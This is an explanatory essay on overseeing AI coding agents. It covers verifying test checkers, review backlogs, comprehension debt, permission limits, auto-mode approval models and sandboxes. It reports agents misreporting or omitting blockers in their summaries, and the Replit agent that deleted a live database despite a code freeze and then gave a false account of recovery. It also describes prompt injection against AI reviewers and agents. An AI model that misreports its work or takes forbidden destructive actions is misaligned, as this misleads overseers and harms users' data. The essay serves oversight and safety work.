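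The remedy is to test the checker before relying on it. Li and colleagues did this for every unit in LoopsBench, using a solution they knew to be correct. They required three things of each unit's tests:

- All of them pass with the full correct solution. Otherwise an honest agent could never finish.
- None of them pass in the empty starting project. Otherwise the agent would get credit for doing nothing.
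- At least one fails when the solution contains only the earlier units that this one builds on. Otherwise the tests wouldn't show whether anyone had built the unit itself.

They rewrote any test that the correct solution failed, and they repaired the environment if a test couldn't run at all. Checking that the correct solution passes would have exposed every faulty test in Vaid's experiments.

Developers usually have no correct solution for a feature that doesn't exist yet, but they can test a check with known bugs. They can put 20 bugs into a copy of the program, one at a time, and count how many get past the check. If four do, the best estimate is that the check passes 20% of wrong work, although with only 20 bugs the real figure could easily be 10% or 40%. Bugs from the project's own history make the check look better than it is if someone added a test after fixing each one, so it helps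 to have a colleague invent some new ones. The same method works for a model judge. A team would probably learn more from an afternoon of this than from any published error rate, because the result applies to its own code.

Even so, these bugs imitate honest mistakes, so they don't show how well the check will work on code from an agent that has spent 12 hours learning what passes it.

### What the agent leaves out of its report

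At the end of a run, the developer usually starts with the agent's own account of what it did. In the sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues studied, agents misreported their work in about a quarter of the command-line episodes in which developers objected. A report with no false statements can still mislead by leaving out something that went wrong.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, both models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce them.

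Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the similar scores on the other tests. Mowshowitz argues that they amount to a decline, because tests become more misleading and tasks harder as models improve. Even without that argument, the narrower finding shows that a newer and more capable model can be worse at reporting problems, and a developer may not notice because the reports will read just as well. The finding also shows that this behaviour depends partly on instructions. The improvement applies to Codex with OpenAI's added instructions, so a team that runs the same model in its own harness may not get the same benefit.

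A missing file can let an omission get past a check. Suppose the refund tests need a file of sample orders and the agent can't find it. Many test tools can skip such tests and still report success for the whole suite. The agent writes that all tests pass, which is true of the tests that ran. If the conversation shows only the word "passed", Claude Code's evaluator has no evidence that the refund tests were skipped.

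Developers can close this gap by making the stop condition more exact. For example, they can replace "all tests pass" with "412 tests run, 412 pass and none are skipped". They can also ask the agent to end with a list of everything it skipped, replaced or couldn't find, and to write "none" if there was nothing, so that an omission becomes a false statement that somebody can check. The test results should come from the system that ran the tests, so that the developer can compare the agent's account with a record the agent didn't write.

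## Reviewing the agent's work and keeping an understanding of the code

Once an agent's work has passed its checks, somebody usually still has to approve it. In most software teams, a second developer reads each pull request, comments on it and decides whether to merge it. This practice descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. It takes up 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026).

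### What a reviewer contributes

Suppose a pull request changes how the online shop applies vouchers. The reviewer might catch a defect, such as two vouchers together pushing a total below zero. By reading the change, the reviewer also learns how vouchers work and can fix the voucher code when the author is on holiday. A good reviewer protects the design too, for example by pointing out that the shop already has a function for rounding prices and that a second one will eventually give different results. By approving the change, the reviewer also shares responsibility with the author for what reaches customers.

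Reviewers aren't especially good at finding defects, the best-known of these aims. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, suggested small improvements and asked what the author had intended. A 2015 article, also about Microsoft, concluded that reviews there didn't catch deep errors in logic and were valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. So a tool that finds more bugs than a person takes over the part of review that people did worst.

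### More changes than anyone can read

Suppose agents propose 20 changes a day, each takes 30 minutes to review, and the developer has four hours a day for reviewing. The developer reviews 8 changes a day and leaves 12 unreviewed. After a five-day week, 60 changes are waiting. Clearing them would take 30 hours, or seven and a half days of reviewing, even if the agents proposed nothing new. To keep up, the developer would have to review for ten hours a day or spend only 12 minutes on each change.

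Hiring doesn't solve this if the new developers also run agents. Each new developer can review 8 changes in four hours a day but adds 20, so the queue grows by another 12 a day. Changes also get harder to merge as they wait, because the rest of the code has changed since the agent wrote them.

A single pull request from an agent with a standing goal can cause the same problem. The 25-hour Codex run that Choi described produced about 30,000 lines. If a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, reading them all takes 100 hours, or five working weeks at four hours a day.

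*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads. The most common reaction to heavier review loads was to read less carefully. Developers also reported being less wary of AI-written code because it looks so tidy. These are practitioners' opinions, and the researchers present the resulting theory as something to test.

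### Ways to shorten the queue

The simplest remedy is to limit the agents to proposing eight changes a day. This gives up less than it seems to, because customers don't benefit from a change while it waits in a queue. The developer can at least choose the eight most useful changes.

Smaller changes are easier to review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several studies which found that maintainers merge larger agent-written changes less often. But splitting a change that takes 30 minutes to review into three that take 10 minutes each saves no time by itself. A reviewer may also approve three sensible pieces without noticing that together they duplicate an existing feature.

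The developer can also sort changes by risk. If 5 of the 20 changes affect payments or personal data, the developer can spend 30 minutes on each of those and six minutes on each of the other 15, for a total of four hours. Agarwal and colleagues expect this kind of policy to shorten waiting times, whereas a rule that sends every change to a person lengthens them. The weakness of sorting is that a risky change can look harmless. For example, a new sentence on the refund page could promise customers 30 days to return an item when the shop allows 14.

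Many teams now use AI reviewers. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has already overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. AI reviewers don't get tired after reviewing many changes. One source in the collection that Agarwal and colleagues studied claims that the AI review tool CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with a false-positive rate of 15%. Another says these tools catch style problems but miss faults that appear only when many customers use the program at once. However well the tools find bugs, no colleague learns how vouchers work when software reviews the code instead.

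The developer can also review evidence instead of code, such as test results, screenshots from before and after, or a comparison of old and new order totals. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that test results were easier to review than the code itself. But one practitioner compared this kind of review to tasting a dish instead of reviewing the recipe. Even with reliable evidence, the reviewer learns only what the program does, not how it does it.

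### What happens to agent-written pull requests

Most research on this subject uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. The much-studied core of AIDev covers December 2024 to July 2025, so many papers from 2026 describe agents from well before the goal commands existed.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 61% of 11,048 closed agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had been merged. Studies disagree about whether agents have a lower acceptance rate than people. The first AIDev comparison found that they do, and another study found that maintainers merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote by hand in the same projects. But Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found higher acceptance for Claude and Codex than for people.

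Merge rates also differ between tools. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to be merged than those from Copilot, Cursor or Devin, with odds about seven times Devin's. The difference from Codex wasn't significant. This doesn't prove that Claude wrote better code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Claude, Codex and Cursor use the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may have thrown away bad attempts before anyone else saw them.

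A rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. In a sample that researchers labelled by hand, most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or builds and tests failed.

Human review of these pull requests was patchy at first. In the AIDev core, 39.7% of them received a review or comment from any account besides the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. In a different set of projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed for longer, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. Projects still merged the agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less.

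The developer who started an agent often reviewed its pull requests too. Nobody else examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author. I am more inclined to call them the author when they wrote the goal, since they are likely to overlook whatever the goal left out.

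Reviewers may also be paying less attention to each change. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests by July 2025. They approved 27.9% of these pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

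Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality. The rise was clear only for Copilot. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the data were compatible with no change.

Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this result and their own, but both could be true. More pull requests can get a review while each review gets shallower, and the two trends cover mostly different periods.

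### How much agent-written code survives

The September release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the code agents write ends up in developers' commits (saved sets of changes). Its data are logged sessions from open-source developers, most of them using Claude Code. The widely quoted figure of 44% comes from the April 2026 release.

The calculation counts every line the agent produced, including lines it later replaced. If an agent writes 90 lines and then replaces 10 of them with 10 new ones, it has produced 100 lines. If the developer deletes 30 of the 90 that remain and commits the rest, the survival figure is 60%. In the real data, developers' deletions were also the largest loss, at 29.8% of everything the agents wrote.

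The rise from 44% to 59% doesn't show that agents improved that much in five months, because the two releases cover different groups of developers. Between them, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Both figures are probably too high, because a developer who abandons a session completely leaves no log to count.

A line that survives into a commit can still be wrong, and somebody may delete it a week later. The survival rate was 65.0% when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code and 55.9% when developer and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

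Their security results give some reason to suspect that developers review code less closely when agents write almost all of it. A static analysis tool flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, 0.15 in commits written by both people and agents, and 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. However, these warnings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, and the projects developers hand over completely may differ from the others, so the agents may not have caused the whole difference.

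*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers and found that 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who did this even once, and most developers have probably approved a colleague's bug as well.

### The argument for ending mandatory review

Monperrus proposes that agents review most changes. Despite the paper's title, a person would still approve those that are high-risk, involve new architecture or fall under regulation. The proposal rests on the premises that agents can serve every aim of review faster and at greater scale, that human review of agent-written code has no future, and that the drawbacks of mandatory review now outweigh its benefits.

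**Agents can serve every aim.** An AI reviewer can read the whole project and its history, while a person often sees only the changed lines. It can also fix a suspected fault and run the tests instead of leaving a comment. Monperrus's evidence on AI reviewers dates mostly from 2022 to 2025, and the paper's main benchmark measures bug fixing, not reviewing. Today's models are much stronger, so the premise is probably closer to true for defects and style than that evidence can show.

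Monperrus raises the objection that the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. A model that tends to write a certain vulnerability may also tend to overlook it. Monperrus suggests using several reviewers based on different models and requiring them to agree. This helps catch some errors, but not violations of requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of faults. But if 10% of faults break an unwritten rule, all three will miss those and some others, so more than 10% of faults will get through.

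A colleague who dealt with angry customers last spring may know the unwritten rule about refunds. Monperrus leaves to people the changes that depend on requirements no agent can access, but these changes are hard to recognise in advance. The new pricing code would have looked routine to anyone who hadn't thought of refunds.

A stranger can also attack an AI reviewer by hiding a comment in a pull request that tells the model to approve it, a trick that doesn't work on people. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists, which is a serious problem for open-source projects that accept changes from anyone.

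Monperrus argues that teams should protect the architecture through design documents and separate meetings, because reviewers of individual changes rarely discuss it. That is reasonable for large decisions, but a duplicate rounding function is too minor for a meeting, so a reviewer still has to catch it. An AI reviewer that can search the whole project may well do this better than a person.

The premise is weakest for shared knowledge. An agent can explain every change in writing, but colleagues have to read the explanations, and 20 a day create another backlog. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate. The paper also lists awareness of colleagues' work as an aim of review but never explains how agents would provide it.

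Monperrus argues that human review of agents' code is a dead end because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and faster agents only lengthen the queue of changes to review. The calculation with 20 changes a day supports the second claim. For the first, Monperrus cites the 2015 article about Microsoft, which appeared years before coding agents. The study by Yu and colleagues is better evidence, but it has the problems described above. Developers do still reject a lot of agents' work when they look at it. In SWE-chat, they pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, but they were working with the agent at the time, so this doesn't show that a colleague reading the pull request later would be as critical.

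Monperrus argues that the costs of human review now exceed its benefits, because the cost stays the same while the number of faults only a person would catch keeps shrinking. The paper offers no calculation, but the answer depends on how often people catch such faults and how much the faults would cost. Suppose a 30-minute review costs $50, and in one change out of 200 the person finds a fault that the AI reviewers missed. The review pays for itself if such a fault would cost more than $10,000 on average. Charging thousands of customers twice could easily cost more than that, though a misspelt label would cost far less.

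This supports Monperrus's practical proposal better than the general claim that review is no longer worthwhile. It also counts only the faults found, but review may also enable a colleague who reads the payment code today to repair it in an emergency next month.

A team can make one person accountable for the checkout without asking that person to approve every line, just as managers already answer for code they have never read. But the person needs the authority to stop a release and enough knowledge to see when that is necessary. Someone who approves 20 changes a day without time to think about them will be blamed for a failure but can do little to prevent it.

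### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Comprehension debt is the growing gap between the code that exists and what its developers understand. Lulla and colleagues describe it as the individual counterpart of cognitive debt, a term the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses for a team's loss of shared understanding.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, tells of a student team that built a product quickly and got stuck in the eighth week. Simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey separates three kinds of debt:

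| Debt | Where it is | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | In the code | Three functions round prices in slightly different ways |
| Cognitive debt | In people's heads | Nobody can predict what a change to vouchers will do to refunds |
| Intent debt | In missing documents | Nobody recorded why customers can't combine two vouchers |

AI may reduce the first kind by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two grow. Developers who write code by hand come to understand at least part of how it works, but those who accept an agent's version can skip that effort. In Storey's view, a team's members need to know enough between them to change the system safely, but no one person has to understand all of it.

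Cognitive debt is hard to see because the program keeps working. Storey lists some warning signs: developers avoid changing certain parts, changes have surprising effects, newcomers take a long time to become useful, and people no longer know which colleague to ask. A team can also have too low a "bus factor", the number of people it could lose before nobody understood the system.

Developers have always worked with code they didn't fully understand, including programs they inherited and answers they copied from websites. Storey accepts this but argues that the debt now builds up faster. Asking an agent to explain the code helps a developer understand how it works, but is less help with why it was written that way. If nobody recorded the reason for the voucher rule, the agent has to guess it from the code. The developer also has to know that there is something to ask about.

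It is uncertain how much damage this does in practice. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which examines what practitioners write about the problem, says it is still unclear when the debt starts to matter.

### Can people extend code that an agent wrote for them?

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from an experiment with 54 computer science students. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. Half used Aider, an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

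The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Nobody had told them about these tests in advance.

Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions. They were hardly better at adding the new features, even though they started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. Their poorer understanding of the code roughly cancelled out the advantage of starting from a better program.

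The gap in understanding appeared in three of the four question types. It did not appear in questions about how the game would behave if a piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to what a developer needs for maintenance. Some of the other questions asked students to recognise functions or lines from their program, and people unsurprisingly remember code better when they typed it.

Among the agent's users, beginners submitted programs as accurate as those of stronger students but understood them less well. A manager couldn't have told from the finished programs alone who could explain them.

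The way students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. The seven who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted edits automatically by sending their next prompt. But the groups were tiny, and the students who accepted changes file by file already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

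The participants were students working on a small game with a model from 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. A stronger model would probably write a better game, but wouldn't by itself make anyone understand the code. The bigger limitation is that the students had to extend the game without an agent. Developers can usually use the agent again, so the experiment is most relevant to cases where they can't, or where the agent keeps failing and a person has to work out why.

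The students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower but still preferred the agent, with one saying, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Practices for keeping an understanding

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This is probably the surest way to keep an understanding of the code, but it is slower, so it makes most sense for the parts of a program where mistakes would be serious.

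For everything else, Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. In the shop, a colleague who took no part in the two-day pricing project could trace a refund through the new code and predict what would happen if the customer had used a voucher. The team would then test the prediction. If it was wrong, they would learn what they had misunderstood before it affected a customer. An hour of this with five people takes as much time as ten 30-minute reviews, so a team with a long review queue has to accept some delay to gain that understanding.

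Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody approves agents' work out of habit. Rotation also spreads knowledge of the code, although a reviewer who doesn't know it will take longer.

Teams can reduce intent debt by recording decisions when they make them. Storey warns that the reasons are hard, and sometimes impossible, to recover later. An architectural decision record is a short note of what the team chose, why, and what it rejected. A note such as "customers can't combine vouchers, because totals went below zero" takes a minute to write and could keep people and agents from repeating the mistake.

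Storey also built a tool for this purpose. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes guided paths through a project that connect users' needs with the design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI suggests new stops and looks for outdated ones, while people choose what matters and check the connections. The paper demonstrates the tool on its own code, but this doesn't show whether teams understand their programs better after using it.

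That division of labour reflects Storey's warning about letting AI write all the documentation. Accurate explanations that nobody has read can make a team look well informed, and its members may not notice that they don't understand the code until they have to change it themselves. Storey suggests a more drastic remedy for code the team no longer understands. Because agents have made code easy to produce, the team can have a feature rebuilt with different tests or a different design, and use the work to recover its understanding. This only helps if people take part in the decisions the second time.

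## Limits on what the agent may do alone

Tests and reviews keep bad code out of a program, but an agent can do damage before anyone reviews its work. If it deletes the online shop's order database overnight, rejecting its pull request in the morning won't restore the orders. Developers therefore also limit what an agent can do while it works, and each limit adds some time to the work.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs in delay |
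|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Any command that a person recognises as wrong | The agent waits at every request |
| Allowed-command list | Unlisted commands running without approval | None for listed commands; the agent waits at all others |
| Isolated environment | Reaching files and servers outside it | Setup, and a halt when the job needs something outside |
| Separate working copy | Agents overwriting each other's files | Merging the copies afterwards |
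| Restricted credentials | Using a password or access token for more than the task needs | A wait when the task turns out to need more access |
| Protected branch | Unchecked code entering the shared version | Waiting for tests and reviewers |
| Token or time budget | Endless runs | Unfinished work until somebody extends the budget |
| Pause control | Further damage once somebody notices a problem | All work until somebody resumes the run |
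| Escalation | Guessing at a decision that belongs to a person | Waiting for the answer |

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file or running most commands. If an overnight goal needed 600 approvals at ten seconds each, the developer would spend 100 minutes of the night approving requests. If the developer went to bed, the agent would stop at the first request. A goal command doesn't solve this, because it only starts the next turn, and a permission request can stop the agent mid-turn. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with these permission settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

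People also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from spring 2026, reported that users accept 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they evidently do say no when a request seems worth reading.

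An experiment in the August article is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a real customer database would probably do better. Those low stakes don't as easily explain why testers refused less often later in a session.

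A list of allowed commands reduces the number of permission requests. For example, a developer can let the agent run the test suite without asking but still require approval for everything else. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in effect allows everything, because a Python program can delete files as well as run tests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for this tendency of people who are tired of approving requests to grant far more access than the work needs.

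### Letting a second model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model handles approvals instead of a person. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether the command looks risky, and if it does, the model reasons about it more carefully before allowing or blocking it. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

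In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode blocks this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. Of the 116 it missed, the tester had refused six and approved 110. The spring article reports a higher miss rate. Of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at Anthropic, the system missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had detected the danger but treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic said the system was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves each action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live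 systems themselves.

False alarms can also interrupt long runs. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the spring test. At that rate, a run of 5,000 actions would have about 20 false blocks, enough to send the session back to a person who may be asleep.

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83% with it, though OpenAI has since updated the feature. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test shows little about auto mode's effect.

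Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Nearly all the evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval comes from Anthropic or firms it hired.

### Boundaries that don't depend on anyone's judgment

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits what an agent's commands can reach, so a command that a person or model wrongly approves still can't delete a file outside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs to limit both which folders the agent can change and which servers it can contact. An agent following planted instructions could otherwise send out any secret it can read over an open network, or alter the system's files to escape the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent can run commands without asking, which cut permission requests by 84% in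 Anthropic's own use.

Sandboxes take work to maintain, however. Developers have to configure each new tool, and an agent that needs to download a package or call a payment provider's test server will stop until somebody allows the connection.

A separate working copy, usually a Git worktree, is a second folder with its own version of the project's files. It lets two agents change the same code at the same time without overwriting each other's work. They can still make incompatible changes that somebody has to reconcile later, and they can still reach files outside their folders. On Windows, a "junction" makes a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one, so a careless delete command can follow it and delete files outside the project. SC Media UK reported a junction-related deletion in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

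An agent's credentials determine what it can do to systems outside its folder. A developer at the shop can give the agent a database login that can only read test orders. Better still, the agent never holds the important credentials. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's principle that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". In the web version of Claude Code, these credentials stay outside the sandbox. A separate program checks each request to the code server, confirms that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real credential.

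A branch is a separate line of changes to the code. If the team protects the main branch, the code server refuses any change to it that hasn't passed the required tests and reviews, whatever the agent tries. The drawback is that changes have to wait for review. The protection also covers only code, so an agent whose database login allows deletion can still destroy customer orders.

### Budgets, pauses and questions

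Lulla and colleagues cite a report of a loop for repairing failed builds that used roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours. A budget would have ended that run sooner. Besides tokens, developers can limit the hours, the number of attempts and the number of agents working at once. A budget that is too tight wastes the work the agent has already done, for instance by stopping a database migration halfway. Budgets also do little to prevent sudden damage, since an agent can delete a database with a single command that uses few tokens.

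A pause control stops the agent from acting further but doesn't undo what it has already done. How quickly the agent is paused depends on how soon someone notices the problem, so the control works best with alerts.

An escalation rule sets out in advance when the agent must stop and ask the developer. Osmani recommends writing down before each run who gets involved and when, along with the goal, scope, permissions, evidence and budget. A rule that is too broad brings back approval fatigue. One sensible rule is to ask before doing anything that can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 2,000 actions would ask 16 questions. Even one question can hold up the agent overnight if nobody answers until morning, unless it can work on something else in the meantime. When Claude Code runs without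 a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process after too many actions are blocked.

### How much freedom developers give

The sample of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. The study also examined Claude Code sessions from when manual approval was still the default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

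These results are compatible because reviewing permission requests and interrupting the agent are two ways of catching the same mistake. If the agent is about to edit the wrong folder, a new user refuses the permission request and has no need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned the requests off sees the mistake in the agent's output and stops the run. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which needs more correction.

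Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption, and the study can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. Experience also may not be the cause of the pattern. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start.

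Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product itself contributed to it.

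Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has newer figures from companies that use Jellyfish's software to measure their developers' work. In its data up to late April 2026, the median Claude Code session lasted one minute, and the longest one in a thousand lasted at least 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Long turns can include idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. Jellyfish studied different users, so its figures can't be combined with the earlier ones to show a trend.

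The February results also don't directly apply today. New users now usually start in auto mode, so their use of automatic approval is no longer strong evidence of how much they trust the agent.

### What public repositories reveal

Lulla and colleagues looked in public code for agents that run without a person prompting them. They started with 36,710 GitHub projects and had 36,487 left after removing duplicates and projects that had disappeared. In August 2026 they searched these for signs of autonomous loops, inspected the 256 that looked promising and confirmed loops in 217, or 0.59% of the total.

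Most of the 217 were modest. Repository events, such as a new pull request, triggered 180 of them, and the usual job was an automatic review. Another 21 ran on a schedule, and 15 used both kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 217, somebody had switched off every trigger by hand, so people do use the pause control.

The researchers had Claude Code record which safeguards the 256 inspected projects used. It found a spending or turn limit in 101, a verifier in 76 and a goal or stop condition in 55. These counts depend heavily on the method, since a stricter search of the committed files for fixed patterns found no goals, budgets or verifiers. A missing stop condition is less worrying in a loop that comments once on each pull request than in one that rewrites code all night.

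The study couldn't measure most of what developers do with standing goals. Its sample didn't include private repositories, where companies keep most of their code. Even for public projects, GitHub has no record of goals typed into a terminal, schedules on a developer's own machine, local worktrees or budgets in the tool's settings. GitHub also lets individuals switch on automatic Copilot reviews for their own account without adding a file to the project. The 0.59% is therefore closer to a minimum for public projects than an estimate of how many developers use loops.

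Counting runs would have exaggerated in the other direction. One project's records listed 6,290 runs of an agent for sorting bug reports, but the agent had not started in any of the runs the researchers checked.

### Levels of autonomy

None of the inspected projects declared how much autonomy its loops had, although practitioners have proposed several scales. Osmani's has six levels.

| Level | Arrangement | When Osmani recommends it |
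|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent suggests and the developer acts | Delicate work, or while the developer is still forming a judgment |
| 1 | The agent acts but asks before anything consequential | Most exploration |
| 2 | The agent does a bounded task with the developer nearby | Most bounded tasks |
| 3 | The agent pursues a goal until a measurable condition holds | Work with a clear definition of success |
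| 4 | Several agents work in parallel on separate parts | Work that divides cleanly |
| 5 | A managing agent hands out work and calls a person when something goes wrong | Work whose coordination is fully written down |

On Osmani's scale, a standing goal is level 3. Levels 4 and 5 add more agents but don't necessarily give any one of them more freedom, so Osmani separates agency (how far one agent goes alone) from orchestration (how many agents run and who coordinates them). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an earlier academic paper, instead ranks autonomy by the user's role, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable agent can still have little autonomy.

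Osmani's main rule, as Lulla and colleagues paraphrase it, is that a team should give agents more freedom only while it is still practical to check their work properly. If an overnight run saves three hours of programming but takes five hours to check, the team should give the agent a smaller job or build a better check first. Under this rule, a team can give an agent more autonomy to rework a payment system than to write documentation, provided that the payment code has strong tests and the team can easily go back to the old version. Osmani nevertheless watches anything financial closely, probably because a missed error there does much more harm.

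Anthropic's February study describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares turns of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The study acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Even if they were, under Osmani's rule a developer who can't easily tell the successes from the failures would have good reason to limit the agent's autonomy.

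Osmani also asks how cleanly the team could undo a mistake. The answer should count at least as much as verification, because even a perfect check cannot recover data once the only copy is lost.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a program with the agent of Replit, a company that sells tools for making and running software in a browser. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, but the agent deleted the program's live database and then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among irreversible errors, although Lemkin did get the data back.

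The freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced. The missing limit was a separation between the development database and the one with real records. Replit supplied both the agent and its access to the database, so it bore most of the responsibility. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate the two kinds of database automatically.

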